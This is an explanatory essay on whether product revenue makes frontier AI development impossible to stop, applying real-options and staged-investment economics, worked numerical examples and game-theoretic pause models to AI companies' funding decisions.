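# Whether commercial revenue makes frontier AI development impossible to stop

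## The argument that revenue makes AI development impossible to stop

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies build some of the most capable AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies earn money from each model while they work on the next. Some people conclude from this that nobody can now stop the development of more powerful AI. If they are right, people who think this technology is dangerous should put their effort into something other than stopping it.

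Unlike frontier AI development, most large research programmes have earned no revenue while the work was under way. A government building a new kind of reactor pays for designs, prototypes and tests, and earns nothing until the reactor runs. Each year somebody has to ask for more money with little to show except progress reports, and the finance ministry can refuse.

An AI company can lose more money every year even if each model it sells earns more than it cost to train. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described this pattern in his industry with made-up numbers on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. It also spends $1 billion in 2024 on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on a third. The company loses $100 million in the first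 year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third, although the first two models each earn twice what they cost to train. Amodei called the example cartoonish, and it leaves out the cost of running the models for customers.

### What the companies build and sell

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code. This learning process is called training. The developer runs examples through a large network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. Those strengths are the model's "weights", and once training ends the company can copy them and run the model as often as it likes. A frontier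 model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so a model stops being a frontier model when others move far enough ahead of it.

Developers do capability research before and between large training runs, experimenting to find better designs, data and training methods. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded from media reports that these experiments used most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024, more than final training runs and serving customers combined.

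Serving customers means running a trained model to answer their requests, which engineers call inference. Each answer takes fresh computation, so the cost grows with use, which is mostly not true of ordinary software. Developers have also found that models do better in mathematics, coding and science when they compute for longer before answering, which raises the cost further.

Training, research and serving customers all need specialised chips in data centres, a capacity the industry calls "compute". A chip that is answering a customer's question cannot train a new model at the same time. But training and serving do not always compete for the same chips. OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves much of its high-volume work on cheaper equipment, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She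 also calls compute the scarcest resource in AI.

Amodei explained the resulting trade-off to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, again with invented figures. In his example, a company buys $100 billion of compute for a year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, for a profit of $50 billion. The company has to order the compute a year or two ahead, before it knows what demand will be. If demand is higher than expected, profit rises but less compute is left for research. If demand is lower, the company has plenty of compute for research but makes less money or takes a loss.

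*Frontier scaling* means building models more capable than any existing one, through larger training runs and capability research. *Deployment* means selling or otherwise providing access to an existing model. A *halt* stops frontier scaling with no date set for resuming, while a *pause* stops it until a set date or until a condition is met. Neither requires a company to switch off the models its customers already use. A halt has to cover research as well as training, because developers could still improve their models through better algorithms if only computing power were limited, as the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out.

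Some people who want more caution do not want a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but said this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

### The argument in steps

In this argument, AI development proceeds in stages. A *stage* is one step of a research programme, after which its backers can decide again whether to continue. For a frontier company, one generation of models is roughly one stage.

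1. The large research programmes that their backers abandoned cost money year after year and promised a return only at the end.
2. An AI company earns income from each model before it finishes the next.
3. That income pays for the next stage, or persuades investors to pay for it.
4. Doubts about the final goal therefore no longer end the programme.
5. Nobody outside the companies can end it either.

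Conclusion: nobody can stop AI development.

An earlier version of the argument appeared in the forum essay *No Summer Harvest*, which put the cost of the next leading model at $1 billion and its value to the American economy at $500 billion or more in a single year. A developer that captured one per cent of that value would take in $5 billion and make a profit of $4 billion. The essay concluded that with so much money on offer, somebody would break any pause. The cost figure is now mainly of historical interest. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, made a more sweeping claim in a post titled "The future of AI is already written". Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, took the post to mean that opponents of full automation cannot win and might as well join in, and he rejected this determinism.

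The contrast between the abandoned programmes and AI depends partly on when money arrives, and investors have a standard way of dealing with time. *Discounting* means counting future money as worth less than the same sum today: at a rate of 10 per cent a year, $110 next year is worth $100 now. *Net present value* is the total of a project's future receipts minus its future costs, after discounting. With receipts R and costs C in year t, and a discount rate r, the formula is

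NPV = Σ (Rₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

A project that costs $100 today and returns $121 in two years has a net present value of zero at a discount rate of 10 per cent, because 121 divided by 1.1 twice is 100. At the same rate, $1 billion that arrives next year is worth about $909 million today, while $1 billion that arrives in twenty years is worth about $149 million. A programme that sells something every year can therefore reach the same net present value with a far smaller total return than one that pays only at the end, which needs either an enormous payoff or very patient backers.

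Past spending does not enter the formula. A *sunk cost* is money that no later decision can recover. If a company has spent $900 million on a model and needs another $100 million to finish it, the company gains by finishing if the model will bring in more than $100 million. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models countries that agree to restrain AI, treats an upfront payment for monitoring as a sunk cost. Once a country has paid it, only the consequences of restarting the race or of waiting count. The billions that AI companies have already spent are likewise no reason for them to continue, so the argument from revenue has to rest on future revenue.

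AI companies say quite openly that revenue pays for the next stage of development. Friar described a cycle in which better models bring more users, users bring revenue, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), she wrote that private capital and commercial partnerships also support growth, alongside product revenue. But sales help to bring in this other money too. Amodei told Patel that a company with no revenue could not raise funds or make deals for compute, which is why no developer puts all its chips into training.

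The argument's central claim is that revenue can sustain AI development even when funders doubt its final goal. For several frontier companies, that goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at nearly all mental work. A government funding AGI as a research programme would want to stop once it lost faith in AGI, but an investor who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still put money into an AI company if the next model will sell. Amodei made a related point on Cheeky Pint, saying that if models stopped improving, a company would take a one-time loss on its last big investment and then return to its previous size.

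Still, that shows only that a company could survive if progress ended. The argument also requires a reason for companies to keep developing better models, and competition may be one. Epoch AI found that models that can run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, and inferred that a company would struggle to keep its market advantage if its models never improved. Amodei similarly told Patel that a developer serving only its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. If so, revenue gives companies both the money to build the next model and a reason to build it.

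The remaining claim is that no outsider can step in. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes close to it. The paper observes that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, that investors have bet on speed, and that governments can regulate only within their own borders. It does not conclude that control is impossible, and it proposes ways to create it, beginning with a public record of who inside each company has the authority to say no. Amodei sounded gloomier in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted in January. He wrote that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain at all.

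### Three meanings of "unstoppable"

"Nobody can stop it" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The argument can mean that *no developer gains by stopping alone*. People in the industry usually raise this objection, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it in commercial terms, as the risk that a company that slows its research may lose its lead to a rival. Anthropic makes a version of the claim in its October 2026 prospectus for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI. These claims assume that the rivals will continue.

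The claim can also mean that *no funder can end the work by withholding money*. A company whose sales cover its costs does not need new investors, and one with large reserves can do without them for some time. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed. When Rosenbacke and colleagues write that capital will not let the companies slow down, they are describing funders who are unwilling to stop the work, rather than unable to. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in instalments, as evidence of demand comes in, which gives a nervous backer several chances to withhold money.

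Finally, it can mean that *no government or group of governments can impose a halt with consequences it is willing to accept*. Governments have closed many businesses, so this claim depends on more than their legal power. A halt would deprive their citizens of better models, require spending on compliance checks, and might give an advantage to a rival country that carried on. The size of that advantage depends on how much the winner of a race would gain. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two self-interested states can more easily keep to a mutual pause when the winner's advantage is smaller.

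Stopping development can lower a developer's profit if it stops alone but raise it if its competitor stops too. In a hypothetical country with two AI developers, if both build a new model, each earns $20 billion a year and spends $12 billion, for a profit of $8 billion. If one stops alone, most of its customers leave and its annual profit falls to $5 billion. If both stop, neither can attract the other's customers with a better product, so each earns $12 billion a year from its existing model and spends nothing on a new one.

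In this case, neither developer gains by stopping alone, since its profit would fall from 8 to 5. Funders cannot end the work by withholding money, since sales more than cover the cost of the next model. But the government can order both developers to stop, which would raise each one's profit from 8 to 12. Whether it does depends on how it weighs the danger against the better models the public would lose.

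If the next model costs 30 instead of 12 and one developer is in a hostile country, each company is short by 10 and has to borrow it from international investors who hope for profits later. Those investors can then stop the work in both countries by refusing to lend. Neither government can do so alone, because it cannot halt the developer across the border, and halting the one at home would hand the market to a foreign rival.

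Even a single developer's incentive to race may depend on what it expects its rivals to do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. When the danger of a catastrophe is neither very low nor very high, the model has two stable outcomes. In one, both firms race, and neither gains by slowing down alone. In the other, both hold back while their technology is not too far ahead of what is safe, and neither gains by breaking away. The firms and the technology are the same in both outcomes, and the difference comes from what each firm expects the other to do.

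### The counter-proposal

If product income keeps frontier scaling going, one response is *decoupling*, an arrangement in which a developer's product income no longer depends on building a stronger model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a simple, related idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a company temporarily stops improving its frontier capabilities and uses all its compute to serve customers.

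## How a staged research programme is valued and when it should stop

Backers can use net present value to estimate the worth of a research programme that pays only at the end. The textbook rule is to go ahead if the net present value is positive, which assumes that they decide only once. In practice they can decide again after every stage, which changes both the programme's value and when they should stop it.

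Economists study these decisions with the theory of real options. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, after learning more. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder buys the share if it becomes worth more than that price, and otherwise loses only what the option cost. A firm that owns a patent or a mineral deposit can similarly develop it later or leave it alone.

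The theory matters most when a firm cannot recover what it spends and does not yet know how the investment will turn out. Dixit and Pindyck stress both conditions in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel. If demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not pay much for the plant. Likewise, an AI company cannot get back the computing time it used on a finished training run. The firm must also be free to decide later, or its options are worth nothing.

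In this theory, "should" refers to what is best for the people who pay for the programme. Harm to anyone else counts only if it also leaves the payers worse off.

### Waiting, abandoning and growing

An *option to wait* lets a firm put off an investment until it knows more. In Pindyck's example, a firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year for ever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and then stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a factory built today has a net present value of $300, so under the textbook rule the firm should build it.

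But suppose the firm waits a year and builds only if the price goes up. Half the time it pays $800 next year, which is about $727 in today's money, for sales worth $1,500 today. The other half of the time it builds nothing and loses nothing. The average gain is $386, which is $86 more than the gain from building now. Waiting means giving up a year's sales, though, and if the factory cost less than $642, the firm would do better to build now.

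McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) studies when to invest in an irreversible project whose benefits and costs both change over time. In models of this kind, a firm should invest only once the project's value exceeds its cost by a sufficient margin, because investing gives up the option to wait.

An *option to abandon* is the right to stop a programme and avoid its remaining costs. Unlike the option to wait, which gives a firm a reason to hold back, it encourages the firm to start, because a firm that can quit halfway has less to lose.

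A firm also gets an *option to grow* when one investment makes a later one possible. Pindyck says that options to invest and grow make up a substantial part of most firms' market value. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* examines how the option to grow can conflict with the option to wait, and describes a fairly rich body of evidence that managers delay investment when uncertainty is higher. Rivals can take away the chance to wait, and Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, uses this to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI despite extreme uncertainty.

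### A programme with three stages

A small example shows how the option to abandon works. A research programme has three stages, each of which costs 10 and has a one-in-two chance of success. If any stage fails, the programme ends. If all three succeed, the backers receive a prize of 160, and they get nothing before that. The example ignores discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

The backers can value the programme by working backwards from the last stage. Before stage 3, they have a one-in-two chance of 160 and must pay 10, so their position is worth ½ × 160 − 10 = 70. Before stage 2, they have a one-in-two chance of reaching that position and must again pay 10, so their position is worth ½ × 70 − 10 = 25. Before stage 1, the same calculation gives ½ × 25 − 10 = 2.5. This is more than zero, so the programme should start.

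The backers should refuse if they have to commit all the money at the outset. The three stages cost 30 in total, and the chance that all three succeed is one in eight, which makes the expected prize 20, so the programme would lose 10 on average. If the backers can stop when a stage fails, they always pay for stage 1, but they pay for stage 2 only half the time and for stage 3 only a quarter of the time. Their expected spending is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5, which is 2.5 less than the expected prize.

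Now suppose stage 1 has succeeded, and the backers then learn that the prize will be 50 instead of 160. Stage 3 would be worth ½ × 50 − 10 = 15, so stage 2 would be worth ½ × 15 − 10 = −2.5, and they should stop. If they learn this after stage 2 has succeeded, only stage 3 remains, and they should go on because it is worth 15.

| Next stage | Value if the prize is 160 | Value if the prize is 50 | Smallest prize that justifies going on |
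|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −10 | 140 |
| 2 | 25 | −2.5 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 15 | 20 |

So a programme can become hard to stop without earning anything. The backers should not start the first stage for a prize of 130, but they should continue into the last stage for a prize of 25. By then they have passed two of the three stages at which the programme could have failed, and they have only one left to pay for. The 20 they have already spent does not affect the decision.

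That depends on the stages costing the same. If the three stages cost 1, 10 and 100, the smallest prizes that justify continuing are 248, 240 and 200. Bad news could then stop the programme almost as easily after early successes as before them, because nearly all the spending is still to come. Amodei's hypothetical AI company faces the same pattern, with training costs that rise tenfold with each model. Without any sales, its backers would have good reason to reconsider before every new model.

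Drug companies face a similar sequence of research, trials and launch. *Evaluating Real Sequential R&D Investment Opportunities* (Adkins and Paxson, 2012) models such projects, also working backwards from the last stage. Failure at any stage ends the project, as in the example, but the chance of failure falls as completion approaches. The project's value and the cost of each stage also change over time, so the firm can wait for better conditions before paying for a stage.

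Surprisingly, they also find that a higher chance of failure can reduce the margin of value over cost that a firm should demand before it invests. In their equations, the chance of failure acts like a higher interest rate on the option, making it less valuable to hold, so the firm has less reason to wait. A higher chance of failure still lowers the value of the project as a whole.

### Roberts and Weitzman's stopping rule

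In the three-stage example, the backers learn only whether each stage has worked, unless outside news arrives about the prize. In many programmes, backers gradually learn from the research itself how valuable the result will be. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when backers should stop such a programme. They had written an earlier version in 1979 for the US Department of Energy, following work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how to fund solar power research.

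Their model has three main features. The backers pay for each stage as they reach it, they receive the benefit only after the last stage, and they can stop at any time. Three numbers describe where the project stands:

- C is the expected cost of finishing it from here.
- μ is the current estimate of the final benefit.
- σ is the standard deviation of the final benefit, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth.

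As the backers spend money, C falls and they learn more. Good results raise μ and bad results lower it. Either way, σ shrinks because less remains to be discovered, and it reaches zero at the end of the programme.

To get an explicit rule, Roberts and Weitzman make some simplifying assumptions. The possible benefits follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so when C has halved, σ has halved too. And the backers review the project continuously instead of at a few fixed dates. They should then continue if and only if

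C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

Here Y is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over draws of μ or higher. It equals σφ(μ/σ) / (1 − Φ(μ/σ)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The rule is hard to grasp intuitively, and Roberts and Weitzman admit that "the real justification for the theorem is its proof".

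It is easier to see what the rule does with numbers. If finishing a project will cost another 100, these are the lowest estimates of the benefit at which the backers should continue:

| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest estimate that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

With no uncertainty, the benefit has to cover the remaining cost. With more uncertainty, the backers should carry on even when the prospects are worse. In the last row, they should keep spending even though they expect the result to harm their own interests. A benefit can be negative in this model because a new technology may turn out worse than the one it would replace. The backers would never have to accept that result, because they could stop first, and their spending buys the chance that the estimate will improve a great deal.

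Roberts and Weitzman illustrate this with oil drilling. A seismic test costs little compared with a rig and reveals much about what lies underground. A company that expects to lose money by drilling at a site may still be right to pay for the test, because it will drill only if the result is good.

A single up-front test leaves out the value of being able to stop. Suppose a project has an estimated benefit of 80, a remaining cost of 100 and a standard deviation of 100. Someone who had to commit to the whole project would expect to lose 20. Roberts and Weitzman's formula for the value of a project under continuous review gives a gain of about 11.5, so the freedom to stop is worth about 31.5.

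When uncertainty is large compared with the remaining cost, backers can be right to fund a programme that will probably never be finished. They need unusually good results to keep going, and they usually will not get them. The backers of an abandoned programme may therefore have been right both to fund it and to stop.

Doubt about the final goal of AI development is a reason to stop if it means that a funder has lowered the estimate of what AGI would be worth. If the funder has only become less sure of the estimate, that is a reason to continue in this model, provided that further research can settle the question. Uncertainty that research cannot reduce does not change the rule. The model assumes that funders care only about average gains and losses. A cautious funder who could not afford to lose the money would stop sooner.

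Under the simple rule, the lowest acceptable estimate is always the same fraction of the remaining cost. If σ equals C, that fraction is about 30 per cent, so the lowest acceptable estimate falls from 30 to 15 as the remaining cost falls from 100 to 50. But uncertainty does not always shrink at the same pace as the remaining cost. In developing an aircraft, wind-tunnel tests on small models reveal a lot for little money. Backers of such a project should be lenient at first and strict near the end, when they have learned most of what they can but still have large bills to pay. They should do the reverse if every stage costs the same and reveals the same amount.

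Roberts and Weitzman briefly consider another kind of project, in which the research stages are optional. A firm with a new product can launch it today, drop it, or pay for more market research. It should keep investigating while launching and dropping look about equally good, and decide once one is clearly better. The firm still receives its benefit only once, though, and stops investigating when it does.

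### Costs that become clear only through building

Roberts and Weitzman concentrate on uncertainty about the benefit, but the cost is often harder to predict. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992) distinguishes two sources of cost uncertainty, which have opposite effects on the decision to invest.

*Technical uncertainty* is uncertainty about how much work a project will take, which a firm can resolve only by doing the work. In Pindyck's example, a firm pays $1 for a first phase. Half the time this finishes the project, and half the time the firm needs a second phase that costs $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. If the firm had to finish whatever it started, its expected cost would be $3 and it would lose 20 cents on average. But if it can abandon the project when a second phase is needed, it pays $1 for a one-in-two chance of $2.80, an average gain of 40 cents, so it should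 start.

This firm learns nothing by waiting, so more technical uncertainty makes it more willing to begin. In Pindyck's model without discounting, if the standard deviation of a project's cost is half its expected cost, the firm should start even when the expected cost is up to 20 per cent more than the project will be worth.

*Input cost uncertainty* is uncertainty about prices and rules, which can change even when the firm is not building. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. A firm that invests now gains 20 cents, while one that waits and invests only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average. More uncertainty of this kind makes a firm less willing to begin, and may lead it to stop work it has already started.

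Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power stations at the end of 1982, when many utilities were deciding whether to finish plants. They expected to pay an average of $1,435 for each kilowatt of capacity, which would be worth about $2,000 once complete. If costs had been certain, building would have made sense only up to $1,550, because the money would come back only after about ten years. Technical uncertainty alone raised this limit to as much as $1,881. But at the upper end of his estimates for input cost uncertainty, the limit fell to between $867 and $887. Utilities would then have gained by stopping work even on plants that were 40 per cent complete, assuming they could stop at no cost and restart later.

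Most of this input cost uncertainty came from unpredictable changes in regulation. So a government whose future rules are hard to predict can give companies a financial reason to stop without banning anything. Companies that stop for this reason gain the chance to resume on better terms, so the model supports a pause more than a permanent halt.

Frontier AI companies face both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can be sure how good a larger model will be until someone trains it, and the prices of chips and electricity change regardless of what any one company does. Pindyck expected greater uncertainty to discourage most large industrial projects, but thought research and development could be an exception because technical uncertainty matters far more there. If AI development resembles other research in this respect, not knowing what the next model will cost or whether it will work is a reason to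 try building it, at least as long as the developer can stop afterwards.

### Artificial general intelligence as one distant prize

Roberts and Weitzman assumed that small amounts of research change beliefs by only small amounts, which leaves out sudden breakthroughs. AI has had many such breakthroughs, as well as periods when progress disappointed and funding dried up. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore used a real options model in which a project's prospects can jump up or down at unpredictable moments. They found that how much money and time an investor should put into pursuing AGI depends on how often the jumps come and how large they are on average. They concluded that AGI may be too expensive and slow for most private entrepreneurs.

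Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) published a version of this work two years later as a book chapter, *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that if anyone ever invents AGI, it will most likely be government-funded agencies, a few large corporations, or both.

An earlier model by two of the same economists shows how this reasoning works. *The Radical Innovation Investment Decision Refined* (Bilkic, Gries and Naudé, 2013) covers radical innovations in general, such as penicillin or the mobile phone. In the model, a firm spends a fixed amount on research each year and continuously tracks how much profit its invention would earn if it launched now. A breakthrough can suddenly raise that figure, and a dead end or a competing product can suddenly lower it. The firm ends its research and launches once the profit is high enough to make up for what it has spent and for giving up the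 chance of something better.

The longer this takes, the more interest the spending has to cover. With an annual cost c, an interest rate r and a research period of T years, the total cost by the time of launch is

I(T) = c(eʳᵀ − 1) / r

Bilkic and her colleagues cite a study of 29 radical innovations that took an average of 50 years to develop. A private investor might decline to fund such work because, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, a firm that spent $1 million a year for 50 years would have to recover about $224 million on an outlay of only $50 million.

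Frontier AI companies do not fit the 2013 model, in which a firm earns nothing while it does research and stops its research when it starts to sell. They started selling products long before they had anything they would call AGI, and then kept building more capable models. The model therefore cannot include the cycle that Friar describes at OpenAI, in which sales of existing models help to pay for the next ones. Bilkic and colleagues knew that real companies do not always behave as the model assumes, and mention that Apple kept improving the iPhone after launching it, but they left such improvements out.

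## What changes when early stages earn money

The three-stage programme in the last section paid nothing until its final stage succeeded. Each stage cost 10 and had a one-in-two chance of success. When the backers learned after stage 1 that the prize would be 50 instead of 160, the expected value of starting stage 2 was −2.5, so they had good reason to stop.

Now suppose that success at stage 2 also gives the backers a product to sell, which earns 12 after the costs of making it and serving customers. Income that a stage earns before the whole programme is complete is called an *intermediate payoff*. Stage 3 is still worth 15, so success at stage 2 brings the backers 15 + 12 = 27. Stage 2 is then worth ½ × 27 − 10 = 3.5, so the programme no longer stops.

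On its own, the product would be a poor investment. If the prize were worth nothing, the backers would skip stage 3, and stage 2 would be worth ½ × 12 − 10 = −4. But if the product were worth 24 instead of 12, stage 2 would be worth ½ × 24 − 10 = 2, and the backers should pay for it even if they were certain the prize was worthless.

| Prize | Value of stage 3 | Smallest product income that justifies stage 2 |
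|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 or less | 0 | 20 |

The required income never rises above 20, because backers who have lost interest in the prize can skip stage 3. Income from a product can also be enough to keep a programme going even if it would not have been enough to start it. For example, with a prize of 50 and a product worth 12, stage 1 would have been worth ½ × 3.5 − 10 = −8.25.

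### The condition for a self-funding stage

The same calculation works for any stage. Let C be its cost and p its chance of success. *Incremental revenue*, ΔR, is the income a developer gets only if it completes the stage, over what it would earn by stopping. V is the value of being able to continue to later stages. The developer should go on if

p × (ΔR + V) ≥ C

V cannot be negative, because the developer can always abandon the programme. It includes profits on later products as well as the final prize, so a stage that loses money can still be worth paying for if it leads to a profitable one. The strictest test gives the developer no credit for anything that comes later and sets V to zero:

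p × ΔR ≥ C

A stage is *self-funding* if its expected incremental revenue covers its cost even when the final goal is worth nothing. If the chance of success is one in two, the new product has to add revenue of at least twice the stage's cost, but if the chance is nine in ten, the revenue has to exceed the cost by only about 11 per cent. A developer that can predict its results well therefore needs much smaller sales to justify the next stage.

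### Income that arrives anyway

A company that already sells a successful product will usually earn something from it whether or not it attempts the next stage. Call this income M. If the company tries the next stage and fails, it still earns M. If it succeeds, its total product income becomes N. The two choices are then worth:

- Stopping: M
- Going on: pN + (1 − p)M − C

Continuing is worth p(N − M) − C more than stopping. The existing income, M, matters only because the company has to subtract it from N to find how much the new product adds.

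Suppose the old product would earn 12 anyway, and the new one would replace it and earn 24. Success would double the company's revenue but add only 12, so the stage is again worth ½ × 12 − 10 = −4. If the old product earned 1,000 and the new one 1,012, the company could easily afford the stage but would still lose 4 on average by paying for it.

Existing income, like sunk costs, is the same whether or not a company continues development, so it doesn't bear on the decision. High revenue alone is therefore no reason to continue. Anyone who argues that AI development will go on because AI companies earn a great deal has to show that those companies would earn much less without their next models.

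A real options model leads to the same result when a firm can also choose its timing. Kort, Murto and Pawlina, in *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment*, consider a firm that can complete a project in two steps, each of which adds revenue. Demand fluctuates, and the firm can put off the second step for as long as it likes. It should take that step once demand reaches

Y₂ = [β / (β − 1)] × (I₂ / R₂) × (r − μ)

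Here I₂ is the cost of the second step, R₂ is the revenue it adds per unit of demand, r is the interest rate and μ is the average growth rate of demand. The number β is greater than 1 and depends on the interest rate and on how demand grows and fluctuates. The formula does not include the revenue from the first step.

If the interest rate is 5 per cent and demand grows by 1.5 per cent a year with a volatility of 20 per cent, β / (β − 1) is about 2.4, so the firm should wait until the added revenue is worth about 2.4 times the cost of the second step. Even a stage that would pay for itself may therefore not be worth starting yet, as long as nobody else can take the opportunity away. The model leaves out anything useful the firm might learn by taking the second step, which would be a reason to take it sooner.

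### When existing income discourages the next stage

If a newcomer with nothing to sell could earn 24 from the new product, the same stage would be worth 2 to it, while the established company would lose 4. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, traces this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1962 compared a monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry. Both could invent a cheaper way of making the same good and keep others from copying it. The monopolist had less to gain, because part of the profit from the invention would only replace profit it was already making. Economists now call this the *replacement effect*.

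Arrow's result does not always hold for new products. As Gilbert points out, a company with both an old and a new product can sell them to different customers and earn more than from the new one alone. If the company in the example kept the old product as a cheap version and earned 32 from the two together, the increment would be 20 and the stage would break even. The newcomer might also earn less than 24, because it would compete with the old product.

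Some evidence from the drug industry fits the replacement effect. *Find and Replace* examined how drug companies responded when the US Food and Drug Administration issued a public safety warning about one of their approved drugs. The companies increased their research spending, mainly by buying outside projects rather than starting their own. They had less income from the old drug to lose, although they may also have wanted a new product for their sales staff to sell.

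Existing income can also discourage a company from starting the next stage if doing so interrupts current sales. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, count the profit lost during the interruption as part of the cost of a new technology. An AI company faces this cost when it trains a new model on chips that could have served customers. If those chips would have earned 3, a stage that seems to cost 10 actually costs 13, and a product that adds 24 no longer covers it. The more customers will pay for the current model, the more the company gives up by using its chips for training.

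All this assumes that the old product keeps its customers if the company stops developing a new one. If a rival will make the old product obsolete anyway, the replacement effect disappears. *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi, 2007) shows this for an industry with many competing researchers.

### Paying for a stage without asking investors

Even if income gives a company no reason to continue, it may pay for the work. A start-up without sales has to ask its investors for money at each new stage, and they can refuse. Venture capitalists fund companies in stages partly to monitor managers. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries that spent heavily on research and had few physical assets.

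A company that keeps its profits can avoid these checks. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) shows how with a simple model of drug trials. A company should pay for the next trial if the expected payoff, minus the cost, is at least what the drug would fetch if the company gave up on it. But managers may want to continue regardless, perhaps because their expertise is tied to the project or because they are too optimistic about it. If the trial has a negative net present value, investors will not fund it, because they would expect to get back less than they put in, so only a company with enough cash to cover the expected loss itself can go ahead.

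In the running example, a stage costs 10 and has an expected return of 6, so investors should provide no more than 6. A company with no money of its own must stop, but one with 5 in the bank needs only another 5, which investors can reasonably provide. Its owners will lose 4 on average, but nobody outside the company has to approve the loss.

Guedj and Scharfstein tested whether this happens in practice by following 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials also test whether it works, and Phase III trials repeat the test on many more patients. The researchers compared established drug companies with early-stage ones, which had annual revenue of no more than $30 million. They divided the early-stage companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

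| Type of company | Drugs that went from Phase I to Phase II within two years | Of these, drugs that went on to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, more cash | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |
| Early-stage, less cash | 28 of 55 (50.9%) | 7 of 28 (25.0%) |
| Established | 63 of 139 (45.3%) | 22 of 63 (34.9%) |

Early-stage companies with more cash took more drugs into Phase II, and nearly all of those drugs then stalled. In the early-stage companies' Phase II trials, tumours shrank in about 4 per cent of patients, compared with 12 per cent in established companies' trials. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one or two drugs were reluctant to give up on a drug, and that a shortage of cash restrained these managers.

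The cash was not randomly assigned, so companies with more may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked whether early-stage companies were pursuing more original drugs or larger markets, and neither explained the difference. But these companies had no drugs on the market, so their cash did not come from product sales. The study is therefore better evidence of how managers use money they control than of how sales revenue affects their decisions.

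It also suggests two limits on this freedom. Established companies had far more money than any start-up, yet they stopped more readily after Phase I, probably because their managers had other drugs to work on. Cash-rich start-ups usually went only one stage further. An average Phase II trial cost $23.5 million at large drug companies, while an average Phase III trial cost $86.3 million. A start-up with a little over $30 million could pay for Phase II, but for Phase III it would need more money from investors, who would have seen the Phase II results by then.

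Rising costs could bring investors back into AI decisions in the same way. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a model's sales in a given year cover only a fifth of what the company spends that year on the next model. Such a company would need outside money for every stage.

### What sales reveal about demand

Selling a product also shows a company how much customers want it, which can help it judge whether to build the next one. Suppose a company expects its next product to add 24 on average, so that the stage is worth 2. Sales of the current product then show that the next one will add either 40 or 8, with equal chances. The company should go on if the next product will add 40, because the stage is then worth 10, but should stop if it will add only 8, because the stage is then worth −6.

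The information raises the average value of the opportunity from 2 to 5, because the company can avoid the bad case. It also makes the programme easier to stop, since the company would certainly have continued without sales but now stops half the time.

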